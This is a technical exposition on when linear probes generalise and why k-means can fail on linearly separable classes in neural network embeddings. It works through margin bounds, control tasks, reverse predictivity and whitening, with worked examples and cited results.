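Whether a probe works on new data depends on the margin as well as the number of dimensions. A classic argument about the perceptron, an early learning rule for linear classifiers, shows the margin's role. Suppose every embedding has length at most $R$ and a hyperplane through the origin with unit normal vector $u$ separates the classes with margin $\gamma$. The perceptron starts with $w = 0$ and goes through the examples. Whenever $w$ fails to put an example on the correct side, the rule adds its embedding to $w$ if the label is positive and subtracts it if the label is negative.

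Each correction increases $w \cdot u$ by at least $\gamma$ and increases $\|w\|^2$ by at most $R^2$. After $M$ corrections,

$$M\gamma \le w \cdot u \le \|w\| \le R\sqrt{M}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \le (R/\gamma)^2.$$

If $n$ examples arrive in random order, the classifier's expected error on the next example, averaged over the run, is at most $(R/\gamma)^2/n$. With embeddings of length one and a margin of 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, so with 10,000 labelled examples this average is at most 1%. Like the bound from Cortes and Vapnik, this one does not depend on the number of dimensions.

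The same bound shows why separating random labels is useless. If 768 embeddings of length one are all perpendicular to each other and labeled by coin flips, the widest possible margin is $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036. Then $(R/\gamma)^2$ is 768, which equals the number of examples, so the bound on the error is 100%.

Regularisation usually means adding a penalty proportional to $\|w\|^2$ to the training loss. If a probe has to give every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction, its margin is $1/\|w\|$, so smaller weights give a wider margin. The penalty also makes the probe rely less on directions in which the embeddings hardly vary. In ridge regression, which is least squares with this penalty, a direction with variance $\lambda_i$ keeps a fraction $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \alpha)$ of its unpenalised weight, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty per example.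 The sum of these fractions is the effective number of weights. For an embedding with 10 directions of variance 1 and 758 directions of variance 0.01, a penalty of $\alpha = 0.1$ leaves about 78 effective weights out of 768.

The penalty helps when the classes differ along high-variance directions. If they differ only along a low-variance direction, it suppresses the useful signal along with the noise.

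### How many dimensions to keep

Discarding dimensions before training the probe has a similar effect. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple version of pretraining followed by probing. Pretraining is principal component analysis on unlabelled data, which finds the directions of greatest variance. The probe is a linear regression on the top $m$ components, trained on $n$ labelled examples. The paper derives the exact error in the limit where the numbers of dimensions and examples are all large.

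Part of this error comes from label noise and from signal in the discarded directions. When $m$ is smaller than $n$, this part is proportional to $m/(n-m)$. With 1,000 labels, the factor is about 0.05 for 50 components and 3.3 for all 768. It grows without limit as $m$ approaches $n$, so an unregularised probe does worst when it has about as many weights as labels. With fewer labels than components, the factor falls again, but the probe can then learn only from the part of the space that the labelled embeddings span, which for 100 labels is at most 100 of the 768 dimensions.

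Discarding components is safe only if pretraining has found the right ones to keep. Suppose the embeddings vary equally in all 768 directions except one, where the variance is 1.5 times as large. By the formula Njaradi and colleagues use, the top component found from fewer than 3,072 unlabelled examples is no better than a random direction. With 6,144 examples, its squared cosine with the high-variance direction is 0.4, and with 100,000 it is about 0.95.

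The best number of components to keep therefore depends on how much labelled and unlabelled data are available. If both are scarce, keeping all the components is best. If unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are few, a small number of components works better. With many labels, the probe can use nearly all the components. It is better to keep fewer components when the labels are noisier, and more when the task has little to do with the leading ones.

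Njaradi and colleagues then trained probes for sentiment on Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. With 2,000 labelled sentences, the checkpoints with more pretraining did better with fewer components, as the theory predicts. With larger labelled sets, accuracy kept rising as they added components. With only about 100 labels, the best number of components was high again, which they attribute to a weak match between the task and the leading directions. Using few components when labels are few can therefore fail on real embeddings. It is safer to choose the number on held-out data, which did at least as well as using all the features.

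### Few labels against full labels

Because probes need margin and sample size as well as separability, the best encoder for a large labelled set may not be the best for a small one. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023) studied this for 169 encoders in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, a paper in the proceedings of the 40th International Conference on Machine Learning. They split a probe's error on ImageNet into four parts, which they estimate as follows:

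- **Approximation error** is the training error of a network with the same architecture trained with labels. It is negligible for current encoders.
- **Usability error** is the extra training error of a linear probe on the frozen encoder. It is high when the classes are not linearly separable.
- **Probe generalisation error** is the increase in error on images that the probe has not seen but the encoder has.
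- **Encoder generalisation error** is the further increase on images that neither has seen.

Two extreme encoders illustrate usability error and probe generalisation error. If an encoder gives every image the same vector, the probe's training error is high but does not rise on new images. If an encoder gives every image its own separate dimension, the probe fits the training set perfectly but learns nothing that applies to new images. Dubois and colleagues found that, among real encoders, reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. Usability error was once the largest part of the total, but it fell steadily between 2016 and 2019, and probe generalisation error has been the largest part since SimCLR.

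The accuracies below are for well-tuned linear probes on ImageNet. One per cent of the labels is about 13 images per class.

| Encoder | All labels | 1% of labels | 3 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV, ResNet-50 at four times the usual width | 76.2% | 56.2% | 36.9% |
| MSN, ViT-S/16 | 76.1% | 67.5% | 60.4% |
| MSN, ViT-L/7 | 79.9% | 74.9% | 69.8% |
| MUGS, ViT-L/16 | 80.9% | 74.0% | 68.5% |
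| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 85.0% | 75.2% | 62.9% |

SwAV and the small MSN model are practically tied with all labels but more than 23 points apart with three per class. Dubois and colleagues highlight the comparison between SwAV and a larger MSN model, ViT-L/16. SwAV leads 76% to 74% with all labels and trails 37% to 63% with three per class. Embedding dimension probably explains part of this gap. SwAV's wide ResNet outputs 8,192 numbers per image and the larger MSN model outputs 1,024, while three labels for each of 1,000 classes make only 3,000 examples. A probe on the SwAV embeddings can therefore fit any labels on those examples. Dubois and colleagues list embedding size among the design choices that reduce one kind of error but increase another.

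They also fitted a formula with two free parameters that predicts a probe's error from the estimated parts and the number of labels. It explained 94% of the variance in error for held-out label settings and 96% for held-out contrastive encoders. The estimates can be badly biased on small datasets, so they are more reliable for ImageNet than for a collection of a few hundred images.

With very few labels, text can replace some of the missing examples. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* models a class name as worth a fixed number $\kappa$ of labelled images for a given encoder and type of task. With $n$ real images per class, the name's share of the evidence is then $\kappa/(\kappa+n)$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. DINOv3 has no matching text encoder, so $\kappa$ is zero. Probes on its embeddings are weak with one image per class but match the best reported results with eight.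 On the same features, more elaborate methods had little advantage over a well-regularised linear probe.

Probes also need less regularisation as labels accumulate. *Adapting Multimodal Foundation Models for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) tested probes on CoCa, an image encoder trained with captions. With one to three images per class, the probes worked best with strong weight decay and with dropout, which randomly switches off 30 to 50% of the inputs during training. With 10 or 20 images per class, accuracy was about 92 to 93% whether or not the training images were augmented.

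### Why a random encoder can pass the test

If a probe works on held-out data, the embedding contains usable information about the label, but pretraining may not have put that information there, and it may not be a prominent part of the embedding. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* makes this argument for encoders with random features.

Suppose an encoder computes $d$ random functions of the image, each with values between $-K$ and $K$, and that we want to read out $k$ factors, such as the positions of objects. If a factor varies smoothly enough, it equals a weighted average over all possible random functions, with weights whose mean square is at most some $R^2$. A linear probe on the $d$ available functions can use the same weights and so compute a sample average. As with any sample average, the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/d$. For $k$ factors, the total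 expected squared error is at most $kK^2R^2/d$. To keep the error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$d \ge \frac{kK^2R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}.$$

With 12 factors, $K = R = 1$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the bound requires 1,200 features, about the size of a real embedding. The constant $R$ measures how complicated the factor is in terms of the random functions, and if it is ten times larger, the bound requires a hundred times as many features.

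At realistic sizes, this effect explains only part of a probe's success. With a fixed penalty, a linear probe on an untrained DINOv3 network predicted object positions with an average $R^2$ of 0.41 for large objects and 0.17 for small ones. Pretraining raised these values to 0.89 and 0.87.

### Linear world models and three diagnostics

The paper distinguishes encoders that merely allow a linear readout from encoders that it calls linear world models. Let $\tilde z(x)$ be the factors of image $x$, rescaled to have unit variance and no correlation with each other. An encoder $f$ is a linear world model of these factors, with residual level $\sigma^2$, if

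$$f(x) = W\tilde z(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\,\tilde z^\top\big] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon\|^2 \le \sigma^2\|W\|_F^2.$$

Here $\|W\|_F^2$ is the variance that the factors contribute to the embedding, and $\varepsilon$ is the rest of the embedding. When $\sigma^2$ is small, the embedding is nearly a linear function of the factors. An ordinary probe cannot measure this because it predicts factors from embeddings, so the paper proposes three further tests.

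**Reverse predictivity** measures how well the factors predict the embedding:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|f(x) - W_{\text{rev}}\,z(x) - \mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\|^2},$$

where $W_{\text{rev}}$ and $\mu$ are the best linear fit. Twelve factors can account for at most twelve directions of the embedding, so the score has a ceiling. If $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along the principal components and $r$ is the number of independent factors, the ceiling is

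$$C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}.$$

**Spectral concentration** measures whether the factors lie along the leading components. It is the share of each component's variance that the factors predict linearly, averaged over the top $r$ components.

**Transfer** measures whether a probe trained on images in one visual style, $A$, works in another style, $B$. It is the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true values over images in $B$, after subtracting each style's mean embedding: $\mathrm{corr}\big(w_A \cdot (f(x) - \bar f_B),\, z(x)\big)$.

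Two invented encoders with 768 outputs illustrate the first two tests. In the first, 12 coordinates with variance 1 are the factors themselves, and the other 756 are unrelated to them and have variance 0.1. Reverse $R^2$ is only 0.14, but that equals the ceiling, and spectral concentration is 1. In the second, the factors are 12 of the 756 coordinates with variance 0.1, and the 12 coordinates with variance 1 are unrelated to them. Reverse $R^2$ falls to 0.014, a tenth of the ceiling, and spectral concentration is 0. An ordinary probe predicts the factors perfectly from either encoder's outputs.

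The paper tested the diagnostics in a simulation where a fixed random map turned two factors into 256 numbers. A small network, either with random weights or trained to output the factors, processed these numbers. At a width of 1,024, a linear readout recovered the factors almost perfectly from every version. Reverse $R^2$ was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for the trained one, and 0.99 for a network trained with weight decay. Weight decay probably makes the difference because it penalizes the large readout weights needed for a factor stored along a low-variance direction. Spectral concentration distinguished the networks less clearly at this width, since the random network reached 0.71.

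### Results for real encoders

To test real encoders, the paper introduces SVG-World, a set of scenes with four people and two animals. A program draws the scenes from the same layout variables in two styles, one set in the sea and one in the American West, so the true position of every object is known. On these scenes, DINOv3 embeddings had the forward $R^2$ of 0.88 reported in the previous section, but a reverse $R^2$ of only 0.18. In the sea style, the reverse score was 0.21, about a third of the 0.61 ceiling. An untrained copy of the network reached about a twentieth of its own ceiling.

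The table gives results for DINOv3 and CLIP on several datasets, with the untrained network's score after the slash. CelebA contains face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. dSprites and 3D Shapes contain simple computer-generated images. The SVG-World rows average both styles and use tuned penalties, so the forward score is slightly higher here.

| Data and encoder | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Share of ceiling |
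|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World, DINOv3 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| SVG-World, CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 |
| CelebA, DINOv3 | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| CelebA, CLIP | 0.41 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.11 | 0.28 / 0.11 |
| dSprites, DINOv3 | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes, DINOv3 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |

On SVG-World and CelebA, pretraining increases the share of the embedding that the factors account for, but the embedding is still far from a linear world model. Larger DINOv3 models are even further from one. From the small model to the large one, forward $R^2$ rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while reverse $R^2$ fell from 0.26 to 0.17. This makes sense for a general-purpose encoder, which has to represent much more than the positions of six objects.

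The last two rows show that a high reverse score does not prove that a network has learned anything. In simple images, position, scale and colour account for much of the variation between pixels, and an untrained network's features stay close to its input. On 3D Shapes, raw pixels reach a reverse $R^2$ of 0.84, compared with 0.17 on SVG-World.

The probes transferred only partly between the two styles. With averaged patch embeddings, DINOv3's correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, and the untrained network's fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The gap between them did not shrink, which the paper interprets as a sign that pretraining finds directions that encode position across styles. But correlation ignores errors of scale. With CLS embeddings, the transferred predictions reached an $R^2$ of only 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other, even after rescaling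 to the new style. Pretraining also made little difference for CLIP on this test. Its correlation across styles was 0.34, compared with 0.31 for its untrained copy.

The paper acknowledges several other limits. Low scores rule out a linear world model only for the chosen factors. In two of six comparisons, a different numerical coding of the same factors changed whether the pretrained or the untrained encoder had the higher reverse score. Both variance-based tests also give low scores to factors that an encoder stores along a curve or in low-variance directions.

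This matters for claims that an encoder organises images by some factor, and for methods such as k-means, whose groupings depend on the directions with the most variance. Someone who only wants a classifier can ignore it and measure accuracy on suitable held-out data.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe that predicts parts of speech reads them from a language model's embeddings or learns them itself from the training labels. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "run" might always count as an adjective. A probe can learn this only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

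The probes were tested on ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the sentence it appears in. The real task had 45 tags.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, with a weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe is only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task and far better at memorising, so its extra accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorised a good deal. It could not have fitted a random binary label for each word occurrence in the nearly 40,000 training sentences, but a tag that stays the same every time a word appears is a much simpler pattern.

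Selectivity can also change a comparison between embeddings. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, and that probes use this as a shortcut.

A control task is useful only if success on its random labels comes from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a language model through a prompt, and the method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the study, although another test in the study ranked the method best. The paper questions whether success on the control task comes from the probe, since a probe that could learn the task on its own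 should be able to learn it with any embedding.

Later work has adapted the controls to the shortcut that each experiment might allow:

- *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a language model trained on a benchmark's questions. Besides randomising the labels, it compares the probe with the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets of questions.
- *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicts which internal states from a model's reasoning lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes still beat this control, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

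Another approach keeps the real labels and randomises the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. It trains the same probe on $B$ copies of the network with random weights and computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. The paper tested BERT embeddings of film reviews this way. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomised copies. However, each probe trained on only 900 sentences with 768-dimensional embeddings, and an unregularised probe performs near its worst at that ratio of examples to dimensions, so the result may reflect the sample size as much as BERT.

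Randomised networks can also show where information comes from. When the paper used Pythia to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, the word embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing them through randomised layers reduced this to 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers improved it slightly. Here, most of what a probe finds in a late layer was already in the word embeddings.

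## Why k-means can fail on linearly separable classes

A linear probe uses labels to choose a hyperplane that divides the embeddings. K-means works without labels and tries to minimize the sum of squared distances between points and their cluster's centroid. The clusters that minimize this sum can differ from the classes, even when a wide gap separates the classes.

### Separability is necessary

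K-means assigns each point to the nearest centroid, so the boundary between two clusters is the hyperplane that perpendicularly bisects the segment between their centroids. With one cluster per class, k-means can therefore recover the classes exactly only if they are linearly separable. It must fail on two concentric circles, as *Certifying Global Optimality of Graph Cuts via Semidefinite Relaxation* (2018) points out, because no line separates them.

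Using more clusters than classes loosens this requirement, since several flat-sided regions can together cover a class of any shape, but someone then has to decide which clusters belong to the same class. *Unsupervised machine learning via transfer learning and k-means clustering* (2020) used seven clusters for photographs of six kinds of steel defect, because horizontal and vertical scratches formed separate groups.

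Two classes can be linearly separable even when the hyperplane midway between their means misclassifies some points. A nearest-centroid classifier uses the same kind of boundary as k-means but computes the centroids from labelled examples. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) tested it on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions sorted by intent. With embeddings from the language model E5-Mistral, nearest centroid performed far worse than the other methods. Shrinkage linear discriminant analysis, which also estimates how the points spread around their class means, beat a logistic-regression probe.

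### The two-strip example

Suppose two equally common classes lie on parallel strips at $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, with $x$ spread uniformly over a length $L$. The line $y = 0$ separates them with a margin of 1. If k-means splits the points by class, each centroid sits in the middle of its strip and the cost per point is the variance of $x$, which is $L^2/12$. If it splits the points at the midpoint of $x$ instead, the variance of $x$ in each half falls to $L^2/48$, but each half contains both classes, which adds a variance of 1 from $y$. The total, $L^2/48 + 1$, is lower than $L^2/12$ when $L > 4$, so the k-means objective then favors the split that mixes the classes.

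| | Split by class | Split $x$ in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Any length $L$ | $L^2/12$ | $L^2/48 + 1$ |
| $L = 10$ | 8.33 | 3.08 |
| $L = 10$, with $x$ rescaled to unit variance | 1.00 | 1.25 |

The wrong split has a lower k-means objective than the correct one when $L$ exceeds 4, which makes the strips more than twice as long as the distance between them. Each cluster in the wrong split is half one class and half the other, so the clustering accuracy is 50%, the lowest possible with two clusters. The task is easy with labels. For example, at $L = 10$ the squared distance from the origin to the farthest point is 26, so by the perceptron bound the perceptron makes at most 26 mistakes.

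Dividing $x$ by its standard deviation gives the class split the lower k-means objective. This rescaling is linear, so no kernel is needed. It maps hyperplanes to hyperplanes, so it doesn't affect whether a separating hyperplane exists, but it changes which hyperplane k-means finds.

Wang, Yan and Díaz (2020), in *Efficient Clustering for Stretched Mixtures*, give an example with two normally distributed classes. The class means are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and within each class the variance is 0.1 along the first axis and 10 along the second. The second axis has the most variance but carries no information about the class. They argue for measuring separation by $\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu$, where $\mu$ is half the difference between the class means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within a class. Here this is 10, and the best linear classifier misclassifies only 0.08% of points. Methods based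 on plain Euclidean distance typically need $\|\mu\|^2$ divided by the largest variance to be large, and here that ratio is 0.1.

Wang and colleagues also clustered 6,000 images of T-shirts and 6,000 of pullovers, using raw pixels rather than embeddings. K-means misclassified 45.1% of the images, where chance is 50%. A method that searches for a linear function whose output has two peaks misclassified only 5.2%, so a good flat boundary existed. The sleeves distinguish the two garments, but most of the variation between images comes from the shade and the logos on the front.

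### How far apart the clusters must be

K-means recovers classes that are compact and far enough apart. A common model places each class inside a ball of radius 1, with the same number of points in each. The balls are disjoint if their centres are more than 2 apart, but k-means can still fail to recover the classes. *Probably certifiably correct k-means clustering* (Iguchi, Mixon and colleagues, 2015) gives a counterexample on a line. If the centres are 2.2 apart and the points lie at the ends of the two intervals, they are at −2.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 2.1. Splitting them by class gives a mean squared distance to the cluster centre of 1, while putting −2.1 in its own cluster and grouping the rest gives 0.74. K-means minimises this distance, so it prefers the second split. In this example, the class split has the lower value only when the centres are more than $1 + \sqrt{3} \approx 2.73$ apart.

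In higher dimensions the requirement can come closer to 2. Minimising the k-means objective exactly is computationally hard in general, so Iguchi and colleagues study a convex relaxation. It replaces the search over partitions with an easier problem, and whenever the solution of that problem is a partition, it is the best one for k-means. For $k$ balls in $m$ dimensions, with points spread evenly in all directions around each centre, the relaxation recovers the classes with high probability if the distance between centres satisfies

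$$\Delta > 2 + \frac{k^2}{m}.$$

This threshold is about 2.2 for 10 classes in 512 dimensions and about 15 for 100 classes in 768 dimensions. The earlier *Relax, no need to round* (2014) gives a much better threshold for the second case. It requires $\Delta > 2\sqrt{2}(1 + 1/\sqrt{m})$, or about 2.93 in 768 dimensions, whatever the number of classes. The strips fall far short of both conditions. The smallest ball around a strip of length 10 has a radius of 5, so the centres are only 0.4 radii apart.

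Kumar and Kannan (2010), in *Clustering with Spectral Norm and the k-means Algorithm*, prove a theorem that does not assume any particular shape. Let $\sigma$ be the largest standard deviation of the points around their class means, taken over all directions. For $k$ classes of equal size, the condition is that each point, projected onto the line from its own class mean to any other, lies closer to its own mean by at least

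$$2c\,k^{3/2}\sigma,$$

where $c$ is a large constant. If every point satisfies this, the following procedure classifies all of them correctly:

1. Project the data onto the $k$-dimensional subspace that fits it best.
2. Find a near-optimal k-means solution there.
3. Use its centroids as the starting point for Lloyd's algorithm on the original data.

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points violate the condition, the share of errors is at most proportional to $k^2\varepsilon$.

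Because $\sigma$ is the largest spread in any direction, a single irrelevant direction with high variance raises the separation that the theorem requires. In the strips with $L = 10$, each point is 2 closer to its own mean than to the other, but $\sigma$ is 2.9, so the condition fails. It also fails after rescaling, when $\sigma$ is 1, even though the class split then has the lower k-means objective. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering* (2008) draws the same contrast for what it calls parallel pancakes, where whether a hyperplane separates them depends only on their thickness, but the separation that spectral methods require grows with their width.

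Real classes usually have no sharp edges, so recovering every label is much harder than recovering most of them. If two round normal distributions have means 4 standard deviations apart, about 2% of the points lie nearer the wrong mean. With 10,000 points in a few dimensions, the means have to be about 8.6 standard deviations apart before even one error becomes unlikely. *Cutoff for exact recovery of Gaussian mixture models* (2020) proves that there is a sharp threshold like this, below which no method recovers all the labels and above which a relaxation of k-means does.

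These results concern the best solution or a carefully initialised algorithm. Ordinary Lloyd iterations can stop at a worse solution, such as one with two centroids in one class and one centroid shared by two others. *Relax, no need to round* shows that even with arbitrarily large separation between clusters, common variants such as k-means++ can fail with high probability to recover all the clusters.

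### Whitening

Whitening applies the fix from the strip example to every direction. It finds the principal components of the embeddings and divides each by its standard deviation, without using labels.

With two clusters, the best k-means solution cuts the data at one point along some direction, which lowers the k-means objective by the variance the cut explains. After whitening, every direction has a variance of 1, so only the shape of the distribution along each direction matters. A cut through the middle explains all the variance if the points form two equal, tight groups, 75% if they are spread uniformly, and 64% if they follow a normal distribution. The best k-means solution on whitened data therefore cuts along the direction with the most clearly two-peaked distribution.

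Vieira, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *K-CLUE*, found the strip problem in medical images. Ki67 is a protein in dividing cells, and a standard stain colours nuclei that contain it brown and the others blue. They embedded individual nuclei with seven frozen encoders, including DINOv3 and three models specialised in tissue images. They then kept the principal components that accounted for 90% of the variance and ran k-means with two clusters. They scored the result by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on the Ki67-positive nuclei.

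Linear probes had an AUROC above 0.98 on every encoder. The F1 score of k-means varied by 44 percentage points between encoders and was close to chance for some. Encoder size and training domain did not explain the difference. Clustering worked when variation related to the brown stain occupied the leading components, and whitening reduced the spread between encoders to 1 point. This is a favourable case, because the classes differ mainly in colour. Simple colour measurements also did well, though the best one differed between datasets.

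### When rescaling hurts

Whitening enlarges every direction with low variance, and most of those contain noise. Suppose one coordinate is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and 99 others contain normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The squared distance between two points is on average 4 larger when they come from different classes than when they come from the same class, and noise makes it vary with a standard deviation of about 0.28. After whitening, the difference is still 4, but the standard deviation is about 28. With enough points, averaging cancels the noise in the centroids, but with few points k-means finds groupings that exist only by chance.

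In the extreme case, where there are no more points than dimensions, whitening all the components puts every pair of points at the same distance, as in the tetrahedron from the XOR example. Every split into $k$ clusters then has the same k-means objective. This would happen with the steel dataset, which has 1,800 images with 4,096 features each from VGG16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The first 100 components hold about 80% of the variance, and whitening all 1,800 would raise the other 1,700 components' share from about 20% to 94%. *Unsupervised machine learning via transfer learning and k-means clustering* kept 50 components, whitened those, and reached 99.4% accuracy with seven clusters.

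Principal components have to be selected before whitening, because whitening gives them all the same variance. *Clustering a Mixture of Gaussians with Unknown Covariance* (2021) notes that a whitened mixture of two normal distributions has the same mean and covariance as a single standard normal distribution. A second principal component analysis would therefore not find the direction that separates the classes.

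A milder option is to add a constant $\varepsilon$ to each variance before dividing by its square root, which *Isotropy Matters* (2024) proposes for embeddings used in code search. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the example with 99 noise coordinates has a difference of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 2.6. The same setting still fixes the strips example, where the k-means objective is lower for the class split (0.99) than for the wrong split (1.16). But choosing $\varepsilon$ or the number of components well usually requires some labels.

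*A new model for natural groupings in high-dimensional data* (2019) describes another way whitening can make classes harder to separate. If the classes already differ along a direction with high variance, many slightly inaccurate directions also separate them. Whitening shrinks the signal and enlarges the noise, so only a very accurate direction still separates the classes.

No linear rescaling helps if the classes are stretched in different directions. *Minimax-Optimal Spectral Clustering with Covariance Projection for High-Dimensional Anisotropic Mixtures* (2025) simulated two clusters, one with a variance of 25 in the first half of its coordinates and 1 in the second half, and the other with these variances swapped. The average variance is 13 in every coordinate, so whitening would leave the shapes almost unchanged. A method that estimates a separate covariance for each cluster did better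 than k-means and plain spectral clustering, which performed similarly.

### Boundaries with no gap

In the strip example, an empty gap marks the class boundary even without labels, but other classes have no gap between them. Suppose an embedding encodes patients' ages along one direction, with ages spread evenly from 20 to 80, and the task is to find patients over 65. A linear probe can learn the threshold from labels. K-means with two clusters splits the patients at 50 and misplaces the quarter of them aged 50 to 65. Nothing in the embeddings marks 65 as a boundary, so other clustering methods would also find it only by luck.

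Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, compared linear probes with density-peak clustering at each layer of networks including the convolutional network ResNet152 and a vision transformer, both trained with ImageNet labels. The comparison used 90,000 ImageNet photos from 300 classes. Density-peak clustering estimates how crowded the space is around each point and treats each peak in density as a separate cluster if a sparser region lies between it and the other peaks.

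Probe accuracy rose almost steadily through the layers of both networks. In ResNet152 the clusters had almost no relation to the 300 classes until the last few layers:

| ResNet152 layer | Share of the 30 nearest neighbours in the same class | ARI of the clusters with the 300 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 148 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 151 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 153 | 0.83 | 0.6 |

Neighbouring points came to share a class before separate peaks formed. In the vision transformer the process was more gradual. For the 300 classes, the ARI began to rise at about block 13 and probe accuracy levelled off at about block 18. For the coarser division into animals and objects, the corresponding blocks were about 7 and 11. A third network, iGPT, is an image generator trained without labels. Its ARI was essentially zero in every layer, although around layer 20 about 35% of each point's neighbours shared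 its class.

These results concern density peaks, so they do not measure k-means directly. The ARI also penalises clusters finer than the labels. Between blocks 13 and 18 of the vision transformer, 16% of the images were in clusters made up almost entirely of animals or almost entirely of objects, but there were more than 150 of these clusters, so the ARI with the animal–object division stayed low.

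### Several separable labellings

The same images can be linearly separable by several labels, such as a dog's breed, its pose and the background. Suppose each label has two values and its own coordinate, with background at ±3, pose at ±2 and breed at ±1, and all eight combinations are equally common. Splitting the images by background gives a mean squared distance to the cluster centre of $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$, compared with 10 for pose and 13 for breed. A linear probe can learn any of the three if given its labels, but k-means with two clusters minimises this distance, so it splits by background.

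Whitening turns the box into a cube, where all three splits have a k-means objective of 2. This removes the background's advantage without giving one to the breed. Someone who wants to cluster by breed has to supply that information, for example through a few labels or by cropping out the background.

The classes of interest often account for little of the variance in the embeddings. In the reverse-predictivity tests, scene layout accounted for only about a fifth of the variance of DINOv3 embeddings, although linear probes could decode it well. Preprocessing can also change which factor dominates. Skipping the step that evens out the brightness of the steel images lowered accuracy with seven clusters from 99.4% to 93%, mainly because scratches and inclusions became mixed up. With twelve clusters, five went to scratches, whose brightness varies with their size and number.

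### Clustering datasets unlike the training data

Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, measured how well clusters match the labels as the images become less like the training data. They applied encoders trained only on ImageNet-1k, some with labels and some self-supervised, to 26 datasets without further training. They tuned several clustering methods, including k-means, on ImageNet data only, and scored the clusters with adjusted mutual information (AMI), which resembles NMI but corrects for agreement expected by chance.

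The table shows average AMI differences in percentage points. It leaves out MAE, an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images, which clustered poorly without fine-tuning.

| Datasets | Self-supervised minus supervised | Change when self-supervised encoders are fine-tuned on ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same domain as ImageNet | −9.8 | +11.1 |
| Same classes, changed images (sketches, art, altered backgrounds) | −7.5 | +8.1 |
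| New but similar (scenes, other objects) | −10.7 | +11.0 |
| Fine-grained (car models, bird species) | No significant difference | +0.1 |
| Far from ImageNet (faces, tumour tissue, digits, satellite images) | +4.1 | −5.8 |

Training with labels makes the differences between the labelled classes prominent in the embedding. This helps k-means when the new classes are similar to the labelled ones and hurts when they are not. The averages hide variation within groups of datasets. Among the fine-grained datasets, supervised encoders did better on cars and birds, while self-supervised encoders did better on aircraft and flowers.

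Some low scores arose because the clusters matched a different grouping from the labelled one. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the clusters matched the colour and font of the digits more than the identity of the central digit. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photos, the clusters agreed well with broad groups such as kingdom and phylum, but explained at most 10% of the uncertainty in the species labels.

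Image backgrounds also affected clustering. Lowe and colleagues clustered images from ImageNet-9, a benchmark that places objects on backgrounds from either another image of the same class or a random image. The random backgrounds lowered the AMI from 71% to 60% for a supervised ResNet-50, and from 58% to 40% for the same architecture trained with VICReg, a self-supervised method.

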